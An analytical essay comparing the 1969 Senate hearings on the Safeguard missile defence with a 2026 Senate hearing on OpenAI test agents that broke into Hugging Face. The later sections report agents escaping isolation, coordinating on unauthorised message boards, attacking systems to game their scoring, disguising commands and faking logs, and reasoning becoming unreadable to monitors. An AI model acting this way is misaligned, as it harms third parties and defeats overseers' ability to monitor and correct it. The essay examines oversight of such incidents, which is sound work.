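Much of the technical case against Safeguard could be made without secret figures. *York Testifies on ABM* (York, 1969) gives a short version. It is the statement that Herbert York, a physicist and former Pentagon research director, made to House appropriators on 9 June.

An attacker can send decoys along with its warheads. In space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead travel along the same path, so the defence must either tell them apart or waste interceptors on balloons. Air resistance eventually slows the balloons and reveals the warheads, but only seconds before impact. A defence of silos can wait for air resistance to expose some of the decoys, because a hardened silo can survive a near miss, whereas a city is lost if a single warhead gets close. This was the administration's best argument for switching from defending cities to defending silos. York accepted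 that silos were easier to defend, but he still thought that a large, sophisticated attack would beat the system, and only an attack of that kind could threaten Minuteman.

Radar blackout was harder to assess. A nuclear explosion at high altitude strips electrons from atoms in the surrounding air, and the resulting cloud can absorb or bend radar waves. An attacker could set off an early warhead to blind the radar to later ones, and the defence's own nuclear-armed interceptors could blind it by accident. The effect is weaker at higher radar frequencies, which gave the site radar an advantage over the long-range one. Nobody could run a full test because a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, so both sides were extrapolating from a small number of older tests.

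York told the House members that the radars were an order of magnitude "softer" than the silos they protected, meaning that a much weaker blast would wreck them. The Soviet Union could therefore use its smaller and less accurate missiles against the radars and save its best ones for the Minuteman missiles. Garwin points out that only two site radars were to defend any Minuteman silos.

Supporters replied that Soviet missiles aimed at radars couldn't hit other targets, and that the United States could add more radars and interceptors. But they did not really rebut the premise, and within a year the Pentagon had conceded it. In the House Committee on Appropriations' *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1971* (1970), Packard says that the SS-11, the smaller Soviet missile, might become accurate enough to threaten silos "in addition to its present effectiveness against the Safeguard radars".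 By then the Soviet Union had more than 800 SS-11s in place or under construction.

York's most original point was about reliability. Safeguard might stand idle for years and then have to fire at exactly the right second, after a few minutes' warning, but it must also never fire on a false alarm or without an order from the highest authority. A more sensitive trigger would help with the first requirement and a less sensitive one with the second, and York argued that having to meet both would make the system less reliable. A retaliatory missile doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't have to launch at a moment the enemy chooses.

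Tests also differed from a real attack. On a test range, American crews faced American targets and decoys at a time they knew in advance. In a real attack, ordinary crews would face unfamiliar weapons "in an atmosphere of total astonishment and disbelief". The computer programs would also face unfamiliar conditions, and would have to sort objects, assign interceptors and guide them within seconds. Engineers could test parts of the software against simulated attacks, but only attacks that somebody had thought of. York acknowledged that Pentagon officials knew about some of these differences and were trying to deal with them, but he called the remaining doubt major but unquantifiable.

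The administration's answer was to keep testing while it built. The results that Packard gave in April 1970 were fairly candid:

| Interceptor | Launches | Complete successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spartan | 15 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Sprint | 38 | 19 | 9 | 10 |

These tests covered only the interceptors. Eight months after the Senate voted to deploy the system, Packard said that the work of integrating its major components still lay ahead.

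The Armed Services Committee thought it prudent to resolve any uncertainty about feasibility in favour of confidence in the system. In *Safeguard and National Priorities*, a speech given five days before the vote, Muskie (1969), the Democratic senator from Maine, objected that this ignored the Soviet response. Soviet planners would assume that Safeguard worked perfectly and build more missiles to overcome it, so the United States would face a larger Soviet force whether or not Safeguard worked.

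### How would Moscow respond?

York had described the same process to the House. He blamed the "Fallacy of the Last Move", the belief that a defensive weapon can't accelerate an arms race. He cited an example from around 1960, when Americans heard about a possible Soviet missile defence and began to think about placing several warheads on one missile to get through it. This became MIRV, a missile whose warheads can each strike a different target. By 1969, the fear that the Soviets would put MIRVs on the SS-9, their largest missile, was one of the main arguments for Safeguard.

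York predicted that Safeguard would start another such round, because planners on each side prepare for the worst. Soviet planners would assume that it worked, American planners would assume that it didn't, and both would ask for more weapons, though he did not claim to know which ones. His history makes the sequence look a bit neater than it was, as he half admits when he says MIRV had acquired other justifications besides penetrating defences.

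Muskie raised a more alarming possibility, that Safeguard and the MIRVs on American missiles could together look to Moscow like preparation for a first strike. Safeguard might look weak against a massive surprise attack, but it would do better against the few missiles the Soviets had left after such a strike. Muskie stressed that he did not think a first strike was the intention.

Officials replied that defending Minuteman was less provocative than the alternative of building more offensive missiles. They planned to deploy Safeguard in phases and review it each year, so they could scale it back if arms talks succeeded. They also presented it as a bargaining chip that would give Moscow a reason to negotiate. York doubted that deployment would affect whether the talks began, but he thought it could seriously hinder a good outcome.

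Doty complains that nobody seriously challenged the administration on these political judgements, which seems too harsh, since York and Muskie both did. He is more convincing when he says that the two camps of scientists mostly answered different questions. A senator could therefore have found both camps convincing and still not known how to vote. Supporters concentrated on whether Minuteman was in danger and left the merits of Safeguard largely unexamined. Opponents granted that Minuteman might become obsolete, perhaps within a decade, but said that submarines and bombers would still deter an attack. They put most of their effort into showing that Safeguard would not save Minuteman anyway.

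### Five per cent or twenty-five

The best-known technical dispute of the hearings was about the first of those questions, how many undefended Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack in about 1975. Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, calculated that about 5 per cent would survive, while Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, put it at about 25 per cent. In a force of 1,000, that is the difference between 50 surviving missiles and 250.

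Both men considered an attack by some 420 to 500 SS-9s, the force that forecasters expected the Soviets to have by 1975. They disagreed about what those missiles could do.

| Input | Wohlstetter | Rathjens |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing failed missiles during the attack | Yes, by well-known methods | No; he knew of no evidence that either country could do it |
| Chance that a warhead destroys its silo | 95% | Lower, because he chose different values for the warheads and silos |
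| Minutemen that survive | About 5% | About 25% |

The first row refers to "reprogramming", which means redirecting spare missiles to silos whose assigned missiles have failed. Some missiles in any large attack fail to launch or fail in flight, and an attacker that can detect these failures at once and reprogram needs far fewer weapons. Garwin accepts that this is feasible in principle. But he notes that the attacker might have to compute hundreds of trajectories within seconds, or choose among a great many stored ones, and that some warhead designs might need mechanical adjustment. He would have preferred to aim two warheads at every silo. The Pentagon had considered reprogramming for Minuteman and rejected it.

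A hypothetical attack shows how much each assumption matters. Suppose that 500 SS-9s, each carrying the three warheads that Packard said it could, attack 1,000 silos, and that one warhead in five fails to arrive. Without reprogramming, the attacker assigns two warheads to 500 silos and one to each of the others. With perfect reprogramming, every silo receives at least one working warhead and 200 receive two. The failure rate is invented, as is the 80 per cent in the table, which represents tougher silos or weaker warheads.

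| Chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo | Silos that survive without reprogramming | Silos that survive with reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 17% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |

The top left figure is close to Rathjens's answer and the bottom right figure is close to Wohlstetter's. Changing either assumption alone accounts for only about half of the difference between them. The arithmetic is simple (Doty says high-school mathematics is enough), so the two men would have agreed if they had used the same inputs.

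All four results depend on an assumption neither man disputed, that each SS-9 could send three accurate warheads to three separate silos. If each missile carried only one warhead, 62 per cent of the silos would survive even with perfect reprogramming and the 95 per cent kill rate. This assumption affects the results more than the two disputed ones combined, and it was uncertain. Packard told House appropriators in April 1970 that Soviet tests had not yet shown the flexibility needed to target separate silos, although American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets would probably develop it within a few years.

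Neither percentage showed whether Safeguard was worth buying. Enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a small Soviet force without it, and a large force would exhaust the interceptors or destroy the radars, so Safeguard could make a difference only against a force between those two sizes. Doty argues that 500 SS-9s fell at the peak of its usefulness, so the figure that both sides adopted happened to make the best case for it. The Soviets could keep building until their force was too large for Safeguard, and Garwin thought that the useful range might be so narrow, perhaps 10 per cent of the force, that they would have had trouble building a force inside it even if they had wanted to.

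The committee could probably have exposed most of this by having the two witnesses fill in the same table and then recalculate with each other's numbers. Instead, the argument continued in letters to *The New York Times*.

### The operations researchers' inquiry

Wohlstetter wanted a professional verdict on the conduct of the debate, and at his urging the Operations Research Society of America appointed a committee to investigate it. (Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions.) The Society's governing council accepted the committee's report in May 1971, with five of the council's 12 members objecting, and published it that September.

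The report identified the assumptions behind the two survival figures and some small errors by Rathjens. It praised Wohlstetter for preparing thoroughly and criticised Rathjens rather severely. It found fault with six people in all, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner.

The Society's most useful finding was that the experts had contradicted each other because they had assumed different enemy capabilities, warhead yields and silo strengths, and that these differences were not evident during the debate. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported this conclusion as a warning in a review of the Pentagon's computer models. It is strong evidence that senators, who knew that two eminent men disagreed but not why, could not have properly understood the testimony.

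Critics objected first to the scope of the investigation. The committee examined the vulnerability of Minuteman but largely left aside whether Safeguard would reduce it, which excluded most of the opponents' arguments. Near the end of its long appendix on the debate, the committee did call both sides' failure to connect Minuteman's losses with the other American forces "a basic failure to deal with a most fundamental issue". Garwin counted 63 pages of criticism of individuals and fewer than two on the administration's avoidance of that issue. Douglas Brooks, an operations researcher who liked the report's general guidelines, thought the committee should have condemned both sides.

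Doty also accuses the committee of double standards. It allowed Wohlstetter to assume reprogramming because he hadn't claimed that either country could do it yet. But it was much stricter with Panofsky, who doubted that the Soviets could pin Minuteman down by exploding submarine-launched warheads above the silos while they attacked the bomber bases. The committee held that anyone who disputed that such an attack would work must examine every reasonable tactic and show that none would succeed. Hardly any witness could meet that standard, for Safeguard or anything else.

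The procedure drew even more criticism. None of the six belonged to the Society, whereas Wohlstetter did. Panofsky first heard about the investigation when he received the report. Garwin compared the exercise to a court with no rules, no limits on its jurisdiction and no safeguards for the accused. Doty feared that fewer scientists would testify if a professional body they didn't belong to might publicly judge them afterwards.

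The Society's vice president, Leslie Edie, answered that statisticians may criticise the statistics of someone who isn't a statistician, and that a committee with limited means had to limit its subject. The editor of the Society's journal added that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as a speciality in a directory of scientists for years. These are fair points, although the editor's applies to only one of the six. Doty, who clearly sympathised with the ABM's opponents, noticed that among people he knew who had detailed knowledge of the issue, every opponent of the system disliked the report and every supporter but one approved of it.

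The inquiry came two years after the vote, too late to inform it. Doty proposed instead that each committee hire a small, balanced group of respected scientists for the two-year life of a Congress. They would help choose witnesses, question them at the hearing, demand written answers and recommend another session if testimony still conflicted. He rejected full courtroom procedure because committee members would have to immerse themselves in technical detail as a judge does, leaving little time for anything else. His plan suits the problem with the survival figures, where no one competent was there to ask a follow-up question.

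### What the advisers wrote in secret

The science advisers' Strategic Military Panel, under the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, spent the autumn of 1969 reviewing ways to defend Minuteman. Drell summarised its conclusions in a secret letter on 23 December, four months after the Senate vote. The letter survives in an unofficial transcription with a covering memorandum, *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense* (Lynn, 1970). In the memorandum, Laurence Lynn explained the letter to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser.

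| Question | Public testimony | Drell's secret letter |
|---|---|---|
| Was Minuteman in danger? | Officials feared for it by the mid-1970s; York thought this possible but not probable | Soviets had about 240 warheads that could credibly attack silos; the Army's study assumed 1,500 by mid-1974 |
| Would Phase I help? | Packard called it a beginning of protection; York said that Safeguard could not protect Minuteman | It would save at most 20 more missiles from the assumed attack |
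| What was holding the system back? | York stressed reliability and unrealistic tests; Packard reported good progress | Software set the date of deployment |
| Was there a better design? | Panofsky and others favoured a cheaper defence built for silos | Alternatives cost 35–50% as much against the largest assumed threat, and about the same against a smaller one |

Each side had been partly right. Wohlstetter's low estimate of surviving missiles looks reasonable for the attack that the Army's analysts assumed. If 1,500 warheads all arrived at 1,000 silos, each with the study's 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, about 55 Minuteman missiles would be left. But Phase I would raise that to only about 75, and the government wanted at least 300, so the critics were right on the question the Senate had to decide. The public dispute over whether 50 or 250 missiles would survive also looks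 less important, because both figures are below 300.

The panel estimated that protecting 300 silos against the largest assumed threat would cost at least 8 to 10 billion dollars, but that the Soviets would have to spend a similar sum or more to build that threat. On cost alone, a defence designed for silos might still be worthwhile. The panel was therefore more favourable to missile defence than York, who thought that the offence would win.

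The figure of 20 missiles came from the Army's own missile-defence agency, which was seeking money for a successor to Safeguard and so had a motive to disparage Safeguard. Lynn suspected this and told Kissinger that the Army was "vigorously poormouthing" the system. But he also thought there were strong technical arguments against deploying any more Safeguard components to defend Minuteman.

The Army didn't finish this study until December 1969, so it would be unfair to accuse the administration of hiding it from the Senate that August. The accusation is fairer for 1970, when the administration asked Congress to expand Safeguard. Drell had written that the defence of silos alone could not justify spending another billion dollars on the system in the coming year. In April, Packard told House appropriators that Phase I would be "particularly useful for protection of some of the Minuteman fields",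 a description from which members would not have guessed "at most 20 missiles". He also gave other reasons for expansion, including defence against China, so his request didn't strictly contradict the panel.

Lynn worried that when the Army's view leaked, it would strengthen the opposition's case against Phase I as well as against expanding Safeguard. This is good evidence that at least one White House aide thought technical facts could change votes.

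### The votes, the treaty and the closure

The Senate voted on Nixon's Safeguard system on 6 August 1969. Senator Margaret Chase Smith proposed barring all money for Safeguard while allowing research on other missile defences. Her amendment tied at 50 to 50, which was enough to defeat it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added a 51st vote against. Senators John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart proposed a milder amendment that allowed research on Safeguard but not deployment. It lost by 51 to 49, so the system went ahead.

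The hearings probably helped make the vote so close, but it is hard to say how much. Congress had funded Sentinel with little argument a year earlier, and now half the Senate opposed its successor, partly on technical grounds. In the speech explaining his vote, Muskie cited an "impressive array of scientific skepticism" and repeated the critics' points about untested computing and exposed radars almost exactly, which suggests that he understood the testimony. But he had announced his doubts soon after Nixon's speech in March, and he said that the debate had not resolved them. He also spent much of his speech on Vietnam and poverty at home. The hearings seem to have given him better reasons for a position he already leaned towards.

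Protest did more to end Sentinel than testimony did. Doty attributes Nixon's change of plan to the size of the opposition, which had started with the Army's search for land near cities. In *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative*, Baucom (1989), the official historian of a later missile-defence programme, found more generally that the public paid little attention to missile defence while it remained a research project. Intense debate broke out when the government proposed to deploy something and faded when deployment was no longer under consideration. The hearings took place during one of these debates, so their effect is difficult to separate from that of the protests, the press and the scientists' own campaign.

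The best evidence that a decision changed comes from 1970. The administration asked for a larger Safeguard, including more of the thin nationwide defence against China. John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and had led the fight for Safeguard the year before, became convinced that the nationwide part was inadequate and took the lead in cutting it, with no obvious partisan reason to do so. Doty credits the revived debate and the system's opponents. But that spring Packard had also told Congress that China's first long-range missile was running about a year late, which weakened the case for a defence against it.

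Having to ask Congress for permission also slowed the deployment a little. Packard said Phase I was eight to ten months behind schedule and attributed three of those months to waiting for Congress.

Arms talks with the Soviet Union began in November 1969, and in May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited each to two missile-defence sites. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one. Supporters of the American system could say it had worked as a bargaining chip, since the United States was building it and so had something to trade away. Opponents could say they had persuaded the world that large missile defences were dangerous. Doty dates the shift in Soviet opinion to late 1967 and 1968, before any of these hearings, and believes that years of private discussions had greatly helped it. Talks might have started in 1968 if the Soviet Union had not invaded Czechoslovakia that August. So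 the hearings can't have begun the process that led to the treaty, although the narrow votes may have made American negotiators keener to settle.

Only the North Dakota site was finished. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House voted to shut it down the next day. The Army closed it early in 1976. By then the treaty limited the site to 100 interceptors, and the Soviets were deploying the multiple warheads that both sides had argued about in 1969. Since then, the critics' point about numbers had become much stronger, and the government had spent billions of dollars.

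## What did the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack add to the public record?

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a public hearing on a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents. It heard from five outside witnesses but nobody from OpenAI, whereas in 1969 the Senate heard from the officials who wanted to deploy Safeguard. OpenAI and its outside investigators had written about the attack a month earlier, so each claim in the testimony can be compared with their accounts to see how much was new.

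### What was public by 26 August

An AI agent is a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, for example by running programs and reading the results. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its agents were at cyberattacks. The agents were meant to stay in an isolated environment, but some reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to store and share code and AI models. The break-in was already public when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Nine days later Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during similar tests, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*.

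OpenAI later said that the agents had also entered accounts on four other online services. It discussed the incident at the security conference Black Hat on 6 August and published a longer account on 26 August. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, released an independent assessment the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI. METR said it took no payment for the work.

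MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarises the findings. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mostly trying to fool the system that scored their performance, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also looked for ways to hide what they had done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained commands the agents had successfully disguised, though METR described the disguising as small-scale.

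The assessment mainly covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The researchers did not review how OpenAI had investigated the incident or determine when the company became aware of what its agents were doing. Members of Congress asked about these gaps in most of their letters.

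### Letters and replies

Members of Congress sent OpenAI at least five requests before the hearing.

| Date | Who asked | What they wanted | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat), who lead a House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing | Unclear |
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats | Answers to 23 questions by 24 August, and the logs | A reply that pointed to published material, without the logs |
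| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley (Republican) | Answers to 16 questions and internal documents by 1 October | A press statement that pointed to the published report; unclear whether it answered the questions |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Records on wider activity by the agents | Unclear |
| 10 September | Senator Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies to information about the models' risks | The same press statement as for Hawley |

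House Democrats complained in a letter, published by Representative Greg Casar's office (2026), that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs. They asked how OpenAI monitored agents during tests and whether these agents had evaded its controls. Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* notes that the signatories also cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. One of their 23 questions was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. That is a good question because it has a factual answer that only someone with the logs can check.

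But the Democrats were in the minority, so they could neither call a hearing nor issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). On the same day, 19 members asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange public hearings with the companies' chief executives. Johnson had met OpenAI's Sam Altman in June and favoured light regulation afterwards.

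OpenAI replied to the 23 questions. According to a follow-up letter from Representative Greg Casar's office, it cited the Black Hat talk, a blog post, the METR and Redwood assessments and some technical reports. Casar called this insufficient on 2 September and objected again that OpenAI had not released the logs. The published material could be used to answer a question about how the agents had coordinated, but it was much less useful for a question about when staff first noticed, because METR had not looked into that.

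OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to withhold the logs, because a full record of a successful break-in could help the next attacker or expose Hugging Face's systems. But without the logs, outsiders have to trust OpenAI's and METR's summaries. A committee could have asked for a redacted version, or asked to examine the logs in a closed session.

Hawley had more power than Casar, since he chaired a Senate subcommittee and could hold a hearing himself. In a six-page letter, he called it "reckless" that OpenAI had let the tests continue after it knew of the agents' behaviour. He also complained that the outside investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted many details about it. His charge that OpenAI knew seems to come from the company's own report, which prompted the investigation according to *Scoop* (2026),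 by Solender and Curi. The charge can't rest on METR's assessment, which did not settle whether OpenAI knew.

Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote his letter, which his office published in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), in response to newer evidence. *The New York Times* had reported further details of the attack on 3 September, and researchers had found signs that the agents had used public websites to coordinate. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit. He also cited reports that the company's changes had left its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception.

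An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the inquiries from Hawley and Van Hollen by saying that the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report", according to the Associated Press article *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, carried by ABC News (2026). The House Democrats had received much the same answer. Hawley's deadline was the day after his hearing, so the senators could not count on having OpenAI's answers when they questioned the witnesses. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

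### Five witnesses and an absent chief executive

Hawley's subcommittee belongs to the Senate's homeland security committee and oversees disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. It called the hearing "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The witnesses testified under oath:

- Chris Painter, president of METR
- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models
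- Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president of Dragos, a company that protects industrial computer systems

Hawley's panel included two independent evaluators, one of them from the organisation that had investigated the attack, and no AI developer. In the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, by contrast, technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses. As in those hearings, the panel included nobody from a federal agency.

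Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained his absence by saying it had received the invitation on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing and had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. The company did not say that Altman would come on another date.

Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but House Democrats had publicly asked for Altman's testimony seven weeks earlier, and OpenAI had had Hawley's questions for three weeks. OpenAI could also have offered a different witness, such as a head of security, who might have known more about the attack than Altman did. The company did find a senior person for a meeting with the government that week. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*,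 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was with President Trump the day before the hearing to sign a set of voluntary safety standards.

A subpoena would hardly have produced Altman by 30 September, given how long the hospital executive Ralph de la Torre held out against one.

The day before the hearing, Hawley had also announced that he would introduce a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He returned to liability throughout the session, with the slogan "if you break it, you pay for it". Ban and colleagues found that committees with a bill tended to use witnesses to build a case for it in older hearings. Ohm's testimony suited this purpose well, while Painter's was useful for understanding what had happened, whatever one thought of the bill.

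### The testimony, claim by claim

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the witnesses said. The table compares their main claims with what was already public. Written statements are usually much longer than the lines reporters quote, so the witnesses may have given a few facts that are missing here.

| Witness | Claim | Already public? | Type |
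|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test | Unclear | Possibly a new fact |
| Painter | About 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 joined the attack | Yes, since 26 August | Known fact |
| Painter | Agents cheated on the tests and tried to conceal it | Yes, since 26 August | Known fact |
| Hobbhahn | Models already deceive people knowingly while pursuing other goals | Yes, as a research finding | Known, though experts may dispute "knowingly" |
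| Hobbhahn | Models began to reason in ways people can't fully read about 12 months ago | Researchers had observed it by last year | Older finding made prominent |
| Hobbhahn | Nobody has a reliable way to monitor such reasoning | Unclear | Expert's admission of ignorance |
| Hobbhahn | Companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years | Not applicable | Forecast |
| Kokotajlo | AIs may take charge of building their successors, with less human supervision | Not applicable | Forecast |
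| Ohm | Existing law covers some of the harm, but Congress should add strict liability | Not applicable | Legal opinion |
| Gaudette | AI makes attacks on industrial systems faster and easier without inventing new ones | Unclear | Expert judgement |
| Gaudette | An attacker used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed | Unclear | Possibly a new fact |

Painter's figure of 10,000 agents may not have been new, because the long reports of 26 August could contain it, though MeriTalk's summary of the METR assessment does not. The figure deserved more attention than it got, because it allows the other counts to be expressed as proportions. If 10,000 agents took part in the test, about one in eight joined the message board and about one in 14 joined the attack. Well over half of those on the board went on to attack.

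These rates can still mislead. If one internal model accounted for 95 per cent of the attack activity, the important figure is how many of the 10,000 agents ran on that model. Suppose it was 2,000 (an invented number), and that the model also accounted for 95 per cent of the 700 attackers. About a third of its agents would then have joined the attack, compared with almost none of the agents on other models. A senator could have asked Painter how many agents ran on the model. If he didn't know, that would have shown how little OpenAI let its investigators see.

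Painter also told the senators that the Hugging Face attack was "just an offshoot" of a "much more ambitious goal". This matches METR's published finding that the attack grew out of an effort to fool the scoring system. Out of context, however, "more ambitious goal" sounds like a plan against people or companies, when the agents' known aim was to cheat on a test. His account of the agents' attempts to interfere with logs could also mislead, because the reported testimony leaves out METR's earlier description of the faked records it found as small-scale.

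According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Painter also testified more broadly that agents can now complete tasks that would take a human expert days, and that they work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Specialists already knew this, but a legislator might well have assumed that a person was watching during the July test. The limits on human supervision also support Painter's proposal that companies and the government publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Several senators backed the proposal.

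Gaudette's example from Monterrey was probably unfamiliar to most people in the room. An AI system pointed an attacker towards the utility's industrial controls and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. There, a person was misusing an AI system, whereas the agents in July had acted without anyone asking them to attack Hugging Face. Changing passwords gives a water company some protection against both problems, but only a developer can improve how it contains its own agents during a test. Gaudette added that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

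Ohm testified about the law rather than the incident. He said that state negligence and product-liability law might already apply, as might the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. Criminal hacking laws fit less well, he said, because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. He therefore urged Congress to consider making developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if no one was careless, when agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure.

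Others were already testing parts of this. The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". On the day of the hearing, a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban on unfair practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI developers.

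Most of the new facts about the agents that emerged between the August reports and the hearing came from Reuters and OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Reuters had found that the agents used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. A week before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. At the hearing, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, worried that many incidents may never become public, and these September discoveries suggest his concern was justified.

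The hearing put METR's findings on the Senate's record under oath and gave a short version of them to people who would never read a technical assessment. That has some value for legislators who have to vote on the subject, but it contributes less than uncovering new information would have.

### "Minus 12 months"

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and evaluators read it to find out what a model is trying to do. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months," meaning that they had reached that point a year earlier.

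He meant that it had already happened. He explained that in the previous year, researchers studying one OpenAI model had seen reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand. The hearing brought this evidence, by then about a year old, to a wider audience.

How alarming this is depends partly on how much of the reasoning was unreadable, which is unclear from the reported exchange. A few odd words in an otherwise clear passage would be a nuisance to an evaluator, unless they appeared just where the model was deciding whether to cheat. Then they would be a serious problem even if they made up only one per cent of the text. Hobbhahn was also describing a single model, and did not give a rate for the others.

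There is some evidence that models' reasoning was still partly readable in the summer of 2026. METR was able to form a view of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and Hobbhahn himself recommended that developers preserve people's ability to inspect a model's reasoning, which would make little sense if they had lost it entirely. A fair reading of "Minus 12 months" is that models' reasoning had started to become unreadable by then, but a legislator who heard only those three words could easily conclude that nobody can read any of it.

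Asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such systems, Hobbhahn said that researchers had no reliable technical solution. He called training another model to translate their reasoning "a very brittle solution", presumably because people couldn't independently check the translation. Hearings are supposed to bring out admissions like this, which showed the senators that a law requiring companies to monitor their agents' reasoning might, for some future models, require something nobody knows how to do. They could require developers to keep the reasoning readable, although this might reduce performance.

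The senators could have learned more if OpenAI's chief scientist had conceded this point. Hobbhahn studies deceptive models, so they would expect him to emphasise the danger, just as they would expect a company to play it down. For the same reason, the company witness in the earlier numerical example was most informative when he admitted a problem. Blumenthal had already asked about something close to this in his letter three weeks before, when he raised the reports that Astra was harder to audit.

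### The argument about China

Several senators asked what American restrictions would do to the rivalry with China. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, went further and said China would not pause if the United States did. Rick Scott, a Republican from Florida, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life and that the United States has to stay competitive.

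Gallego doubted the premise. He pointed out that the Chinese government severely restricts the internet and social media, and asked why it would let rogue agents operate unchecked in an economy and society it controls so closely.

He was the only one of the four reported to have given a reason that someone could check. His reason weakens the view that a rival will accept any risk to win, because a government that fears losing control has its own motive to restrain agents that evade supervision, even if it doesn't want to slow down in general. But it isn't conclusive, since a government can keep a technology away from the public and still develop it as fast as possible in its own laboratories and army.

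Peters's version was conditional and hard to dispute as far as it went. Whether the condition held depends on what rules Chinese developers follow for agents and how close they are to the American ones. The type of restriction also matters. Better isolation of test environments might delay an American company by a few weeks, whereas a general pause could make it lose its lead. The senators mostly talked about "slowing" and "pausing", although Ernst also favoured stronger safeguards. Hawley proposed liability, which would require neither.

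None of the five witnesses testified as an expert on China, so the panel was poorly equipped to correct senators' claims about strategic effects. In 1969, by contrast, Herbert York could at least point to an earlier case in which one side's defensive weapon had led the other to build more warheads, and officials brought intelligence estimates. The chair could have invited someone who studies China's AI industry, or asked the intelligence agencies for an unclassified statement, since by September 2026 any chair would have expected colleagues to raise China.

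### What only OpenAI could have answered

The largest gap in the public record was what OpenAI's staff knew during the attack. In August the House Democrats had accused the company of failing to notice the incident for several days. In September Hawley accused it of noticing the agents' behaviour and letting the tests continue. Both could be true if staff saw that agents were cheating but missed the break-in at Hugging Face. Better alarms would help with a failure to notice, but if staff noticed and carried on, the company needs a rule about who must stop a test and when.

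Painter could not resolve this because his team had not examined it. He could say what access OpenAI had refused or restricted, which was one of Blumenthal's main concerns, but not why the company had done so or what it had found in the months that METR's assessment did not cover.

Senators could have asked an OpenAI witness whether the company was still using the internal model and whether anything in the model's training had changed since July. If it was still in use, the questions would have covered a current deployment decision as well as a past accident. Senators could also have asked about the Census Bureau's website, a subject on which their disaster management subcommittee had a stronger claim to jurisdiction than usual.

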